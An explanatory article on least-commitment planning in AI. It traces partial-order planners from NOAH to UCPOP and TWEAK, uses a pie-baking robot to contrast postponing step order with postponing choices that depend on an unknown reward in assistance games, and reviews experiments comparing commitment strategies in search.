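# Least-commitment planning and postponing choices that depend on an unknown reward

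## Plans, commitments and unknown rewards

Least-commitment planning is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a planning program postpones each decision until something forces it. For example, a robot baking a pie has to heat the oven and mix the dough. Neither job interferes with the other, so a least-commitment planner includes both in the plan and leaves their order open. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built many planners on this rule, as well as schedulers (programs that assign times and machines to activities), largely because a program that makes fewer early decisions has fewer to undo.

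Now suppose the person who will eat the pie hasn't said whether she wants apple or cherry filling. The robot can make the crust, which is the same for both, but it should leave the fruit alone until it learns more. Postponing this choice seems to follow the same rule as postponing the order of the dough and oven steps, but the reason is different. Either order of those steps will do, whereas only one filling will do and the robot doesn't know which.

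To judge how much these two kinds of postponement share, we need to work out the benefits and drawbacks of each. This also raises the more practical question of whether agents that learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error, without an older-style planner inside them, postpone decisions at all.

The older rule can be called a precursor of the newer behaviour only in the weak sense that it is an earlier principle of similar form. Nobody has shown that one influenced the other. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a formal model of a robot that does not know what a person wants. It compares the model with methods for inferring someone's aims from her behaviour, the theory of optimal teaching, and the economics of employers and employees, but not with planning. This does not rule out influence by some other route,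 but it gives no support to the idea.

### What a planner works with

A classical planner takes a description of the initial state, a goal, and a list of possible actions. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. In the simplest planning languages, any fact missing from the description counts as false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be performed, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. This way of writing actions comes from STRIPS, a 1970s planner that controlled a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

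In the pie robot's kitchen there are flour, butter, apples and cherries. The counter is clear and the oven is cold. The robot has five kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the dough | flour and butter | dough ready; flour and butter gone |
| Heat the oven | none | oven hot |
| Roll out the crust | dough; clear counter | crust in the dish |
| Prepare a fruit | that fruit | filling ready; peel or stones all over the counter |
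| Bake | crust; filling; hot oven | a baked pie with that filling |

A goal is a condition on the final state, such as "there is a baked apple pie". A plan is a set of actions, in some order, that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Making an apple pie takes one action of each kind. The five actions have 120 possible orders, but only four work. The robot must make the dough, then the crust, then the filling, and then bake the pie. The crust must come before the filling because the fruit peelings cover the counter and this robot has no action that clears it. The four orders differ only in when the robot turns on the oven, which it can do at any point before baking.

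Planners find such orders by search. The simplest method starts from the initial state, chooses an action whose preconditions hold, computes the resulting state, and repeats until the goal holds. Suppose the program picks the apples first. It can still mix the dough, but rolling needs a clear counter, and no sequence of actions will produce one. The program then backtracks, which means it returns to an earlier choice and tries another option. With *b* options at each of *n* choices, there are *bⁿ* sequences to search in the worst case. Three options at each choice give 243 sequences for five choices and 59,049 for ten. Much of planning research has tried to keep that number down. One way is to search among unfinished plans instead of states of the world, as least-commitment planners do.

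Classical planning also makes strong simplifying assumptions. The outcome of every action is certain, actions take effect instantly, only the planner's actions change the world, and the planner knows the initial state completely. It also assumes that the planner is given the full goal as input, which matters more for the pie. A classical planner cannot represent that the person probably wants apple but may want cherry. Given the goal "a baked pie, whatever the filling", it will treat both pies as equally good and can choose between them by any convenient rule, such as which fruit is nearer.

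### Deciding on paper and acting in the kitchen

A commitment is a decision that rules out some ways of completing a plan or some later courses of action. A completion is one fully ordered, fully specified plan that an unfinished plan still allows. With both the filling and the time for heating the oven left open, the pie plan has eight completions, four orders for each of two fillings. Choosing apple would leave four of the eight, and deciding instead to heat the oven before anything else would leave two. An unfinished plan like this, a set of steps with only the ordering and object choices made so far, is called a partial-order plan.

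While the program is still searching, it can withdraw any commitment and lose only the computing time it spent working from the bad choice. A robot that peels real apples too early cannot put the peel back on by returning to an earlier choice. It is left with a bowl of peeled apples and a counter it cannot use until someone cleans up. An action that later information shows to be harmful or in need of undoing is called a premature action.

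Some actions are easier to reverse than others. The robot can turn the oven off again and lose only some heat, but it can't turn dough back into flour and butter. An extreme case is the pyrotechnic valve used in spacecraft, which can switch only once. How binding a commitment in the world is therefore depends on the time and materials needed to reverse it, and on whether it can be reversed at all.

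These two sorts of commitment can occur separately, so we can't infer much about how soon a robot will act from how soon its planner decided. A planner may settle every order and every object before the robot lifts a spoon, and if the plan then turns out to be wrong, nothing has happened in the kitchen yet. A planner may also keep its plan loose until the end and still produce a sequence that starts with the apples.

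### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A goal divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state, so it can also express degrees of preference, such as that the person likes apple pie best, would accept cherry, and would be sorry to have no pie. For simplicity, suppose a pie with the filling she wants has a reward of 10 and the other pie has a reward of 0.

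A plan lists actions in advance, while a policy gives an action for every possible situation, such as stoning the cherries if she says cherry. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less. A reward at step *t* is multiplied by γ^(*t*−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the right pie is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, on the fifth step and about 5.90 on the sixth. Unless γ is 1, delay therefore reduces the pie's value even if the pie is just as good.

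The robot does not know the true reward function. It has a set of candidates, here two, and a belief that assigns each a probability. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule as it gets evidence. Suppose apple and cherry start out equally likely and the person takes a peeler from the drawer. She would do this with probability 0.6 if she wanted apple and 0.2 if she wanted cherry, perhaps to peel carrots. The probability of apple then rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75. The calculation needs a model of how she behaves given what she wants, and a robot with a bad model will draw bad conclusions from her actions.

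### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation as a game for two players, and later researchers have come to call games of this kind assistance games. At the start, chance draws an initial state and a reward parameter θ, which here stands for the filling. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw, but only the person sees θ. At each step both of them observe the state and act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the joint value of the person's policy π_H and the assistant's policy π_R as

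$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where *s* is the state, the two *a*'s are the actions of person and assistant, and the average runs over everything that chance decides, θ included. The person's policy may depend on θ. The assistant's may depend only on the history of states and actions up to the present.

The robot and the person share the same reward, so the robot gains nothing from a pie she does not want. This gives it a reason to find out what she does want, even though its objective does not explicitly tell it to, and gives her a reason to teach it. An older model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, treats the person as part of the environment that the robot observes. In the game she is a player, so she may set the apples out before she needs them so that the robot will notice.

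Some versions change who learns what, and when. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) analyses an online version in which the person observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only her actions. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), the person reveals the whole reward function at once, at a random time, and the assistant cannot learn anything about it before then. The paper's example is an empty restaurant preparing for customers whose orders cannot be known in advance. The pie robot is in the same position if the person will say "apple" or "cherry" at some point and give no hints beforehand.

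The last of the basic models is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a single agent that acts while part of the state is hidden from it, in a world where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The pie robot can see the kitchen but not which filling the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every game of their kind reduces to a POMDP whose states pair a state of the world with a value of θ. A kitchen with forty possible states and two possible fillings therefore gives a POMDP with eighty states. They also proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Once the evidence from the peeler has moved that belief to 0.75, the robot no longer needs to remember the evidence.

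In the POMDP that the reduction produces, the number of available actions grows exponentially with the number of wishes the person might have. The single agent is a coordinator, who tells the robot what to do and tells the person what to do for each possible wish. If she has three possible actions, two fillings give the coordinator 3² = 9 different instructions for her, and ten fillings give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) points to this growth and avoids it by exploiting the person's full information. The problem also shrinks if one takes the person's policy as fixed and asks only for the assistant's best response. That is still a POMDP, but the only actions to choose from are the robot's. Even so, POMDPs are hard to solve in general, much harder than the same problems with nothing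 hidden.

### Actions that suit every wish

We can now define the difference between the crust and the filling exactly. Let *Q*_θ(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on, with θ known. A reward-robust action has the highest *Q*_θ for every candidate θ. A reward-dependent choice is one whose best option differs between candidate rewards.

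At the start, mixing the dough has value 6.56 if she wants apple and 6.56 if she wants cherry, and nothing beats it in either case. The same goes for heating the oven. Both are reward-robust. Three steps later the crust is in the dish, the oven is hot, and only the fruit and the baking remain:

| Next action | Value if she wants apple | Value if she wants cherry |
|---|---|---|
| Peel the apples | 9.0 | 8.1 |
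| Stone the cherries | 8.1 | 9.0 |

The right choice of fruit depends on the reward function. An agent that picks the wrong fruit wastes a step on a bowl that earns no reward.

Whether an action is reward-robust depends on which candidate rewards are on the list. If she might also want a pie with a gluten-free crust, mixing ordinary dough is no longer optimal under every candidate. A robot whose list is too short will treat some unsafe actions as safe. A reward-robust action can also be irreversible. Mixing the dough is a commitment because it uses up the flour and butter, but every reward on the original list calls for it.

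A reward-robust action is also different from a compromise. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the robot thinks that θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Then 90 paperclips are worth 45 on average, as are 90 staples, and the mixed batch is worth 50. The mixed batch is the best choice for a robot that must act now, but it is not the best option under either value of θ.

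The proviso "if that reward were known" needs care because an action can be right whichever reward is the true one and still be a mistake for a robot that does not know the reward. Suppose the person is about to leave the house. Mixing the dough is a first step of the best plan for either an apple pie or a cherry pie, but a robot that starts mixing while she puts on her coat may lose its only chance to ask which she wants.

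Larger problems don't divide as neatly as the pie. Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible houses. They observe that digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the goal, while the final decorations require specific knowledge. These stages resemble the crust and the filling, with many steps in between. But even the foundation depends on the house's shape, and in their illustration the assistant starts digging only after the player has marked out the edge. With so many possible houses, probably few useful actions are optimal for all of them, so it is more workable to ask how many of the likely goals an action would suit.

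## How a partial-order planner leaves order and objects open

Least commitment entered planning because planners of the early 1970s ordered their steps before they had any reason to prefer one order to another. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) illustrates the problem with a ladder and a ceiling that both need paint. A painter who paints the ladder first can't stand on it to paint the ceiling. HACKER, a program Gerald Sussman wrote in 1973, relied on what he called the linear assumption. It treated the parts of a goal as independent, achieved them in any order, and fixed the plan if they interfered. Checking every order was impractical, since ten steps have more than three million possible orders.

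A puzzle with three toy blocks shows how the assumption fails. Block C sits on block A, and B stands beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and stacks A on B, but then it has to take A off before it can move B. A program that starts with "B on C" buries A under two blocks, and it has to take B off before it can reach A. The plan that works mixes steps for both halves of the goal. It moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

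### Leaving the order open

NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti built at SRI, orders two steps only when it finds that they conflict. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, pointed out that a plan need not be a single line of steps, even though people and robots usually carry it out one step at a time. He stored plans as partial orderings of actions to avoid "premature commitments" to an order. Tate (1976) describes a system that used NOAH as its planner and was meant to guide an apprentice mechanic through workbench jobs, such as assembling an air compressor. Sacerdoti (1975), in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, used the same representation to monitor the work as it went along.

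Cohen traces how NOAH handles the three blocks. NOAH starts with the two goals unordered and expands each into smaller steps. To put A on B it must clear A and clear B, and to put B on C it must clear B and clear C. It then lists in a table the facts that more than one step affects. A subprogram that Sacerdoti called a critic finds from this table that putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear when the robot moves it, so the critic puts the move of B first. Another critic removes the duplicate step of clearing B. To clear A, NOAH must move C, and since it doesn't yet know where, it uses a placeholder for the destination. Resolving one last conflict, between moving C and putting B on it, settles the remaining order, and NOAH has not had to withdraw any decision.

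That success depended on each critic making the right repair, because NOAH had very little ability to go back and try another. Austin Tate's planner NONLIN kept the partial orders and added a search through alternatives. It also introduced the causal link, a record that one step supplies a condition another step needs. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, had another reason to leave steps unordered. In project planning, jobs form a network, and the methods that schedule them have few options if the planner has already put them in a needless sequence. Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, traced all the planners of this family back to NOAH.

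Engineers must have postponed decisions long before 1975, but neither David Marr nor Herbert Simon supplies a statement of the rule that is clearly earlier than NOAH's. Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave the name "principle of least commitment" to the advice that a visual process should do nothing it may later have to undo. He published this in 1976, a year after Sacerdoti's papers, and the gap is too small to suggest that either man borrowed from the other. On engineering design, *Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) refers back to Simon's description of complex systems as collections of loosely coupled parts. Designers use that idea to divide a car into an engine, a fuel system and brakes. This makes the details of each part easier to postpone, but it is advice about where to divide a problem, not when to decide.

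### Leaving the objects open

Stefik's program MOLGEN applied the rule to the objects that steps use as well as to the order of the steps. It planned gene-cloning experiments, in which a laboratory splices a gene into bacteria so that they make the protein the gene codes for. One test problem was to produce bacteria carrying the gene for rat insulin. A vector, a DNA molecule that copies itself, carries the gene into the bacterium. The goal specified the gene but left the bacterium and the vector open.

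MOLGEN first sketches an abstract plan and then refines it. When it refines "merge the vector with the bacterium" into a particular laboratory operation, that operation requires the two to be biologically compatible. MOLGEN adds this requirement to the plan as a constraint and leaves the vector and bacterium unspecified, rather than picking a compatible pair immediately. In Stefik's terms, it has added a constraint, which partially describes an object, without making a selection, which fully describes one.

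MOLGEN formulates new constraints as it refines the plan. It propagates them by deriving new constraints from old ones, often in a different part of the plan, and satisfies them by finding objects that fit. Suppose the pie robot may use the oven for only forty minutes. Before it has chosen a fruit, a planner of this kind can infer that the fruit must soften within forty minutes. To satisfy a constraint, MOLGEN first searches for a suitable object that the laboratory already has "off the shelf". If there is none, it may later add a subgoal to construct one.

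This works as long as other parts of the problem keep supplying constraints. Sometimes the constraints run out while several options remain, so Stefik (1981), in *Planning and Meta-Planning*, also let MOLGEN guess. The program follows constraints while they determine something. When they don't, it guesses using rules of thumb, and it can undo a guess that leads to trouble. Guess and Undo are two of its four strategy operators. Stefik saw guessing as a way to compensate for the program's limited knowledge. He reported that MOLGEN had planned only a few experiments, and he did not consider it a useful tool for geneticists.

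### What the plan records

By the early 1990s these ideas had settled into a compact form. SNLP, by David McAllester and David Rosenblitt (1991), and UCPOP, by Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld (1992), are its best-known versions. A partial-order plan in this form has four parts:

- the steps chosen so far;
- ordering constraints, such as "Assemble before Bake";
- binding constraints, which state that a variable equals, or differs from, some object or another variable;
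- causal links.

A causal link connects a producer, the step that makes a condition true, to a consumer, the step that needs it. If *p* is the producer, *c* the consumer and *q* the condition, the usual notation is

$$p \xrightarrow{\;q\;} c$$

The robot mixes a crust to assemble the pie, so the planner stores a link from MixCrust to Assemble with the condition "crust ready". The link records why MixCrust is in the plan, and the planner can check every later addition against that reason.

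A partial-order planner can leave the choice of object open by using a variable, just as it leaves the order of actions open by omitting ordering constraints. In the action PrepareFilling(*f*), *f* stands for whichever fruit the robot ends up using. In a world of *n* toy blocks, there are roughly *n*³ ways to move one block from one place to another, and a single action with three variables covers them all.

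The pie example illustrates the algorithm best if we change the earlier kitchen slightly. The steps now compete for a bowl instead of the counter, mixing and rolling the crust are one step, and assembling the pie is a separate step.

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| MixCrust | bowl clean | crust ready |
| PrepareFilling(*f*) | *f* in the pantry | filling ready; bowl no longer clean |
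| Assemble | crust ready; filling ready | pie assembled |
| Preheat | none | oven hot |
| Bake | pie assembled; oven hot | pie baked |

The planner begins with a plan that has two dummy steps, Start and Finish. Start has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the initial state, here that the bowl is clean and there are cherries in the pantry. Finish has no effects, and its precondition is the goal, a baked pie. The planner can then treat the goal as one more unmet precondition and the initial state as one more step whose effects can meet preconditions.

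### The algorithm, one repair at a time

A flaw is an unmet condition or an unresolved threat. A step threatens a causal link if it could make the link's condition false and the ordering constraints still allow it to fall between the producer and the consumer. The planner then repeats the following cycle:

1. If the plan has no flaws, return it.
2. Otherwise pick a flaw.
3. If the flaw is an unmet condition, choose a step that makes the condition true, either one already in the plan or a new one. Add a causal link, put the producer before the consumer, and add any bindings that the match requires. If the step is new, add its own preconditions to the unmet conditions.
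4. If the flaw is a threat, move the threatening step before the producer (demotion) or after the consumer (promotion), or add a binding constraint so that it affects a different object (separation).
5. If no repair is consistent with the constraints so far, backtrack to an earlier choice of repair and try another.

The planner never needs to backtrack over which flaw it picks in step 2, because it must eventually repair every flaw. A poor pick can still make the search much longer.

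This table shows the planner's whole run for the pie. The last column shows how many orders of the real steps the plan allows after each repair.

| Round | Flaw | Repair | Orders allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish needs a baked pie | add Bake | 1 |
| 2 | Bake needs a hot oven | add Preheat | 1 |
| 3 | Bake needs an assembled pie | add Assemble | 2 |
| 4 | Assemble needs a crust | add MixCrust | 3 |
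| 5 | MixCrust needs a clean bowl | link from Start | 3 |
| 6 | Assemble needs a filling | add PrepareFilling(*f*) | 8 |
| 7 | PrepareFilling could dirty the bowl too early | put it after MixCrust | 4 |
| 8 | PrepareFilling needs *f* in the pantry | link from Start; *f* = cherries | 4 |

After round 6 the plan requires only that MixCrust and PrepareFilling come before Assemble, and that Assemble and Preheat come before Bake. MixCrust and PrepareFilling can go in either order, and Preheat can go anywhere before Bake, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 orders. In four of the eight, the robot prepares the filling first, so the only bowl is full of juice when it has to mix the crust.

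The causal link from round 5 runs from Start to MixCrust with the condition "bowl clean", but PrepareFilling could fall between them and make that condition false. The planner can't use demotion because no step can come before Start, so it uses promotion instead, putting PrepareFilling after MixCrust and leaving Preheat where it was. Any of the four remaining orders will produce a pie, so the planner has no reason to choose among them.

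The fruit stays open longer than the order does. From round 6 until round 8, the plan contains a step that prepares some fruit *f*, without specifying which. The pantry condition then binds *f* to cherries, because "cherries in the pantry" is the only fact of the right form that Start supplies.

If the pantry also held apples, Start would contain two matching facts. The planner would try one and go back to the other only if the first led to a dead end. Both lead to a pie, so the finished plan uses whichever fruit the planner tries first. In this version of the algorithm, every variable has a value by the time the planner stops, because the facts in Start concern particular objects. So the planner postpones the choice of fruit during the search, but it doesn't leave that choice to the person who will eat the pie.

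### When there is more than one repair

The threat had only one repair because there was a single bowl and no way to clean it. If the kitchen also had a sink and a step WashBowl that makes the bowl clean, the planner could take the clean bowl in round 5 from WashBowl instead of from Start. PrepareFilling would then threaten the link from WashBowl to MixCrust, and the planner could repair this with either move, having the robot prepare the fruit before washing the bowl or after mixing the crust. Each repair would leave five possible orders, which again differ only in when the oven goes on.

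With two bowls, the planner can resolve the conflict without constraining the order. Suppose PrepareFilling(*f*, *b*) dirties some bowl *b*, and MixCrust uses the blue one. They conflict only if *b* turns out to be the blue bowl. Separation adds the constraint that *b* is not the blue bowl, which leaves all eight orders possible. UCPOP commits to even less. It ignores the possible conflict until the bindings make *b* the blue bowl, since the planner may well choose another bowl for an unrelated reason.

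The planner backtracks when repairs contradict each other. Suppose mixing the crust also dirties the bowl, and the fruit also needs a clean one. If the planner links both needs to Start, each step threatens the other's link. MixCrust and PrepareFilling would each have to come after the other to leave it a clean bowl, which is impossible. The planner therefore withdraws the link from Start to PrepareFilling and adds a WashBowl step to supply the fruit's clean bowl. MixCrust then has to come before WashBowl, and the plan works.

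SNLP uses a stricter definition of a threat. A step threatens a link if it makes the link's condition false or makes it true again. Washing a clean bowl does no harm, but counting it as a threat keeps the planner from reaching the same order twice. Without this rule, a plan that takes the clean bowl from Start and a plan that takes it from WashBowl could both allow the robot to wash the bowl and then mix the crust. SNLP prevents this overlap by forbidding WashBowl between Start and MixCrust in the first plan. Researchers call this lack of overlap systematicity, though many doubted that it necessarily makes a planner faster.

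### Truth in every completion

David Chapman, whose planner TWEAK appeared in a 1987 paper, gave exact terms for asking whether an unfinished plan will work whichever order the robot follows. A condition is necessarily true at a point in a plan if it holds there in every completion, and possibly true if it holds there in at least one. After round 6, "bowl clean" is possibly true just before MixCrust, because it holds in four of the eight orders. After round 7 it is necessarily true, because it holds in all four that remain. The same terms apply to objects. While *f* is open and the pantry holds both fruits, it is possibly true that the pie will be cherry and possibly true that it will be apple, but neither is necessarily true.

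Checking every completion quickly becomes impractical. Twelve steps with no order between them have 479,001,600 orders. Chapman's contribution was a test that gives the same answer without listing them. He called it the modal truth criterion. For simple actions like those in the pie kitchen, a condition is necessarily true just before step *s* if and only if both of the following hold:

- Some step that comes before *s* in every completion makes the condition true. Start counts as such a step.
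- For every step that could come before *s* and could make the condition false, there is another step that always falls between the two and makes the condition true again whenever the first has undone it.

Chapman called the step that restores the condition a white knight. To apply the test, a program compares steps in groups of three, so the work grows with the cube of the number of steps rather than with the number of possible orders.

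After round 6 the clean bowl meets the first part of the criterion, because Start supplies it, but not the second, because PrepareFilling could come before MixCrust with no washing in between. The criterion also shows how to fix this. The planner can order PrepareFilling after MixCrust or, in a kitchen with a sink, add WashBowl between them. TWEAK used the criterion both to test plans and to find possible repairs. Chapman also proved that TWEAK is sound, meaning that any plan it returns will work, and complete, meaning that it can find a plan if one exists.

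### A test that the planner doesn't need

Chapman then considered actions with conditional effects, which occur only if some fact holds just before the action. For instance, PrepareFilling might dirty the bowl only if the bowl is on the counter. The planner then can't tell from the list of steps whether PrepareFilling does any damage, because the bowl's location depends on the other steps and their order. Chapman proved that with such actions it is NP-hard to decide whether a condition is necessarily true. As far as anyone knows, the time needed can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the plan.

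TWEAK's search relies on applying its criterion repeatedly. If each application could take exponential time, least-commitment planning would seem impractical with richer actions, and Chapman and other researchers suspected that it was.

Weld objected that they had confused finding out whether a condition is true with making it true. A planner only has to make it true. It picks a step whose effect supplies the condition, records a causal link, and adds constraints until no other step threatens that link. This is enough to guarantee the condition, and the planner can check it with little computation. A plan may already work in every completion and still fail the check because a link looks threatened. The planner then adds another constraint, but it doesn't lose any solutions because it can try every possible repair.

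UCPOP shows that this works in practice, since it handles conditional effects and is still sound and complete. It needs only one more kind of repair, confrontation. When a conditional effect threatens a link, the planner can make sure that the fact that triggers the effect is false. In the kitchen example, it adds "bowl not on the counter" as a condition for PrepareFilling, and a step that puts the bowl on a shelf can satisfy it. PrepareFilling can then come before or after MixCrust.

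The planner avoids a hard calculation on each plan, but the difficulty that Chapman found remains in the search. The planner can repair each threat in more than one way, and each option adds plans to the search. Chapman's theorem is still correct about checking plans. It was a mistake to read it as a limit on how efficiently a planner could build them.

UCPOP also accepts goals that apply to every object of a given kind. If the goal is that all the fruit is washed, and the kitchen contains apples and cherries, the planner replaces it with two goals, washed apples and washed cherries. The basic version therefore needs a complete list of objects at the start. An extension handles actions that create or destroy objects.

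Even these planners make some decisions earlier than they have to. UCPOP gives each condition exactly one supporting step and protects that choice against every threat. Suppose MixCrust gets its clean bowl from Start, and the plan also contains a WashBowl step just before MixCrust, added for another purpose. If the robot prepared the fruit before washing the bowl, the bowl would still be clean for MixCrust. UCPOP nevertheless treats PrepareFilling as a threat to the link from Start and has to repair it, perhaps by ruling out an order that would have worked. In the 1970s, NONLIN already allowed several steps to support the same condition, and later researchers formalized that idea more cleanly.

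## What postponing decisions saves and costs in search

Ten steps with no order between them can be put in 3,628,800 different orders. A partial-order planner stores one plan for all of them, while a total-order planner, which keeps every plan as a single sequence, may have to build each one separately. The saving matters most when a plan is going to fail. Suppose the pantry holds no fruit. After round 6 of the pie run, the partial-order planner has one plan that allows eight orders, and it detects the missing fruit once. A total-order planner can have eight plans by then, and a simple search will detect the missing fruit separately in each.

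Postponing decisions has two disadvantages. The planner does more work on each plan, because it has to trace which steps come before which instead of reading down a list. It also has no definite current state. With a single sequence, a program can work out exactly which facts hold after each step, but here the state of the bowl after round 6 still depends on the order. This makes it hard to estimate how much work remains, which proved to be the more serious problem in the long run.

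### Two planners that differ in one step

Partial-order planning can be more efficient than total-order planning, but it need not be. Minton, Bresina and Drummond found this in *Commitment Strategies in Planning* (1991), when they tested planning researchers' long-held assumption that postponing decisions saved more work than it added. Their longer 1994 paper, *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, gives the full analysis. It compares two planners, TO (total-order) and UA (partial-order), that differ only in how they place a new step.

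The total-order planner TO and the partial-order planner UA both work backward from the same unmet condition and consider the same actions to supply it. TO then tries the new step at every position in the sequence where it could supply the condition. UA orders the new step only against steps that interact with it, meaning that one step adds or removes something the other needs, or removes something the other adds. UA therefore commits earlier than UCPOP, which can leave two interacting steps unordered until one threatens a causal link. UA's extra ordering ensures that every condition in its plan is either true in all completions or false in all of them, so UA can check a condition in any one completion.

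In the kitchen with one bowl, and with cherries as the only fruit, TO's complete search tree has 16 plans and UA's has 7. Most of the difference comes from the oven. TO makes a separate plan for each point where the robot could turn it on, while UA doesn't specify when. When the filling step is added, TO makes eight versions of the plan. UA makes two, one with the crust first and one with the filling first, because both steps need the bowl.

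Minton and colleagues proved that UA's tree is never larger than TO's. Each plan in UA's tree has one or more completions in TO's tree, and no two UA plans share one. The trees are the same size only if every UA plan is fully ordered. Otherwise UA's tree is smaller, sometimes exponentially.

The extra work per plan is modest by comparison. TO's work grows with the number of steps *n*, and UA's with the number of ordering links *e*, which is at most about *n*². If both planners search breadth-first, examining all plans of one length before any longer ones, the ratio of their running times is, up to constant factors,

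$$\frac{\text{time(TO)}}{\text{time(UA)}} = \frac{\sum_U n_U \, |\mathcal{L}(U)|}{\sum_U e_U}$$

where the sums run over the plans *U* that UA generates and |ℒ(*U*)| is the number of completions of *U*. A plan with ten unordered steps adds about 36 million to the top of the fraction and only about 20 to the bottom.

### When the saving disappears

Planners rarely search breadth-first because it uses too much memory. Depth-first search follows one line of choices to its end before trying another, and the proof about tree size doesn't show which planner will be faster when searching this way. Minton and colleagues ran both planners depth-first on 44 random problems with toy blocks, 25 times each because the planners made some choices at random. On average, UA explored fewer plans and took less time.

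They suspected that tree size was only part of the reason. If a quarter of the branches end in a solution and the solutions are spread evenly, a depth-first search should find one after about four tries, however large the tree is. But solutions tend to cluster, because one bad choice near the top can leave a region without any. A search that enters such a region has to exhaust it before leaving, and these regions are larger in TO's tree.

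To test whether clustering caused UA's advantage, they switched to iterative sampling. The planner follows a random path from the top of the tree to the bottom and, if the path fails, starts again with no memory of it. Clustering hardly affects this strategy because the planner can't get stuck in one region of the tree. UA and TO then explored about the same number of plans, so in this domain UA's advantage depended on the search strategy. This is indirect evidence, from one domain, that clustering was the cause. Both planners did worse than with depth-first search, so the experiment helps explain UA's advantage but doesn't give a reason to use iterative sampling.

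Sacerdoti had given a different reason for postponing order: a planner that waits can make a better-informed choice. Minton and colleagues agreed that this advantage exists in principle and tested it with a common rule of thumb, which is to prefer the ordering that leaves the fewest unmet conditions. In depth-first search on the problems with six-step solutions, the rule improved UA by 88% and TO by 87%, so UA gained almost no extra benefit from the rule by waiting. TO with the rule even outperformed UA without it, in the same toy world that researchers had used to argue for postponement.

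Partial orders also give a robot flexibility when it acts, a benefit separate from search speed. Minton and colleagues thought this a weak justification for partial-order search, because a total-order planner can find one sequence and then remove the orderings the plan doesn't need, which takes little computation compared with the search. If its pie plan heats the oven first, a short check will show that the oven could go on at any time before baking. But this only loosens the plan that the planner has found, and finding the plan with the fewest orderings among all possible plans is NP-hard.

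### Less commitment can mean more search

UA makes some commitments that other planners of its time avoided, but avoiding them does not always reduce search. Minton and colleagues built a third planner, MT, modelled on Chapman's TWEAK, which orders steps only as far as Chapman's truth criterion requires. On some problems MT's search tree is larger than TO's.

The reason is that a set of steps has more partial orders than total orders. Three steps have 6 total orders and 19 partial orders, and four steps have 24 and 219. A planner that can represent all the partial orders may reach the same sequence through several plans. In one example from the paper, each of three steps can supply the conditions that the other two need. TO and UA each generate the sequence of third step, second step, first step only once, whereas MT generates several plans that allow it. SNLP defines threats more strictly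 to prevent this overlap. MT can have the smaller tree on other problems, so we can't predict which planner will search less from which one commits less.

### Order early or order late

Every planner in these experiments had a fixed policy on when to commit. Veloso and Stone's *FLECS* (1995) can change its policy during the search. It works backward from the goal to choose steps and simulates carrying them out. At each cycle it can add a step for some unmet condition, or it can apply a step that is ready, which updates the simulated state and orders that step before all unapplied steps. A switch called "toggle" sets which of these it tries first. Adding steps first postpones the ordering, while applying them first commits early but gives the planner an up-to-date state to reason from. FLECS can undo an early commitment that turns out badly.

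Veloso and Stone designed three painting domains to show that neither early nor late ordering is always better. In the first, a single brush never comes completely clean, so the painter has to use light colours before dark ones. They ran 150 problems with one to fifteen goals. With early ordering, planning time grew exponentially with the number of goals, because the planner would apply a dark colour before a lighter one that was still needed. With late ordering, it grew roughly linearly and the planner never had to backtrack.

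Late ordering did worse in the second domain, where there are several brushes and the painter can use each only once. Because FLECS had applied nothing, every brush was still unused in the simulated state, and FLECS chose the same brush for two jobs. Early ordering avoided this because each brush disappeared from the simulated state as soon as the planner used it.

The third domain asks for three red walls and two green ones, with two rollers that can each hold only one colour. FLECS found no plan within 500 seconds under either setting. When Veloso and Stone changed the switch by hand, so that the planner chose all the red walls before committing to any painting and then did the same for the green, it found a plan in 4 seconds. So a good sequence of settings exists, but Veloso and Stone already knew the solution when they changed the switch. They hoped that a program could learn when to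 switch.

### Postponing the choice of step or object

A planner can postpone more than the order of its steps. The usual partial-order planner still chooses a step for each unmet condition, and a repair for each threat, as soon as it turns to that flaw. In 1996 Joslin and Pollack presented Descartes, a planner that can postpone these decisions too, by storing the alternatives as constraints and settling them later. Their experiments showed that planners could benefit from postponing more decisions than they usually did, but that postponing every decision could be inefficient, so committing early was sometimes better.

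Another planner of that year, FABIAN, postponed only the choice of a new step. Suppose the bowl has to be clean, and the robot could either wash it by hand or put it in a dishwasher. An ordinary planner makes a plan for each method, while FABIAN makes one plan, with an abstract step that stands for either method, and chooses between them later. Its designers showed that this can save an exponential amount of search and argued that, at worst, FABIAN explores a slightly larger space of plans than SNLP does.

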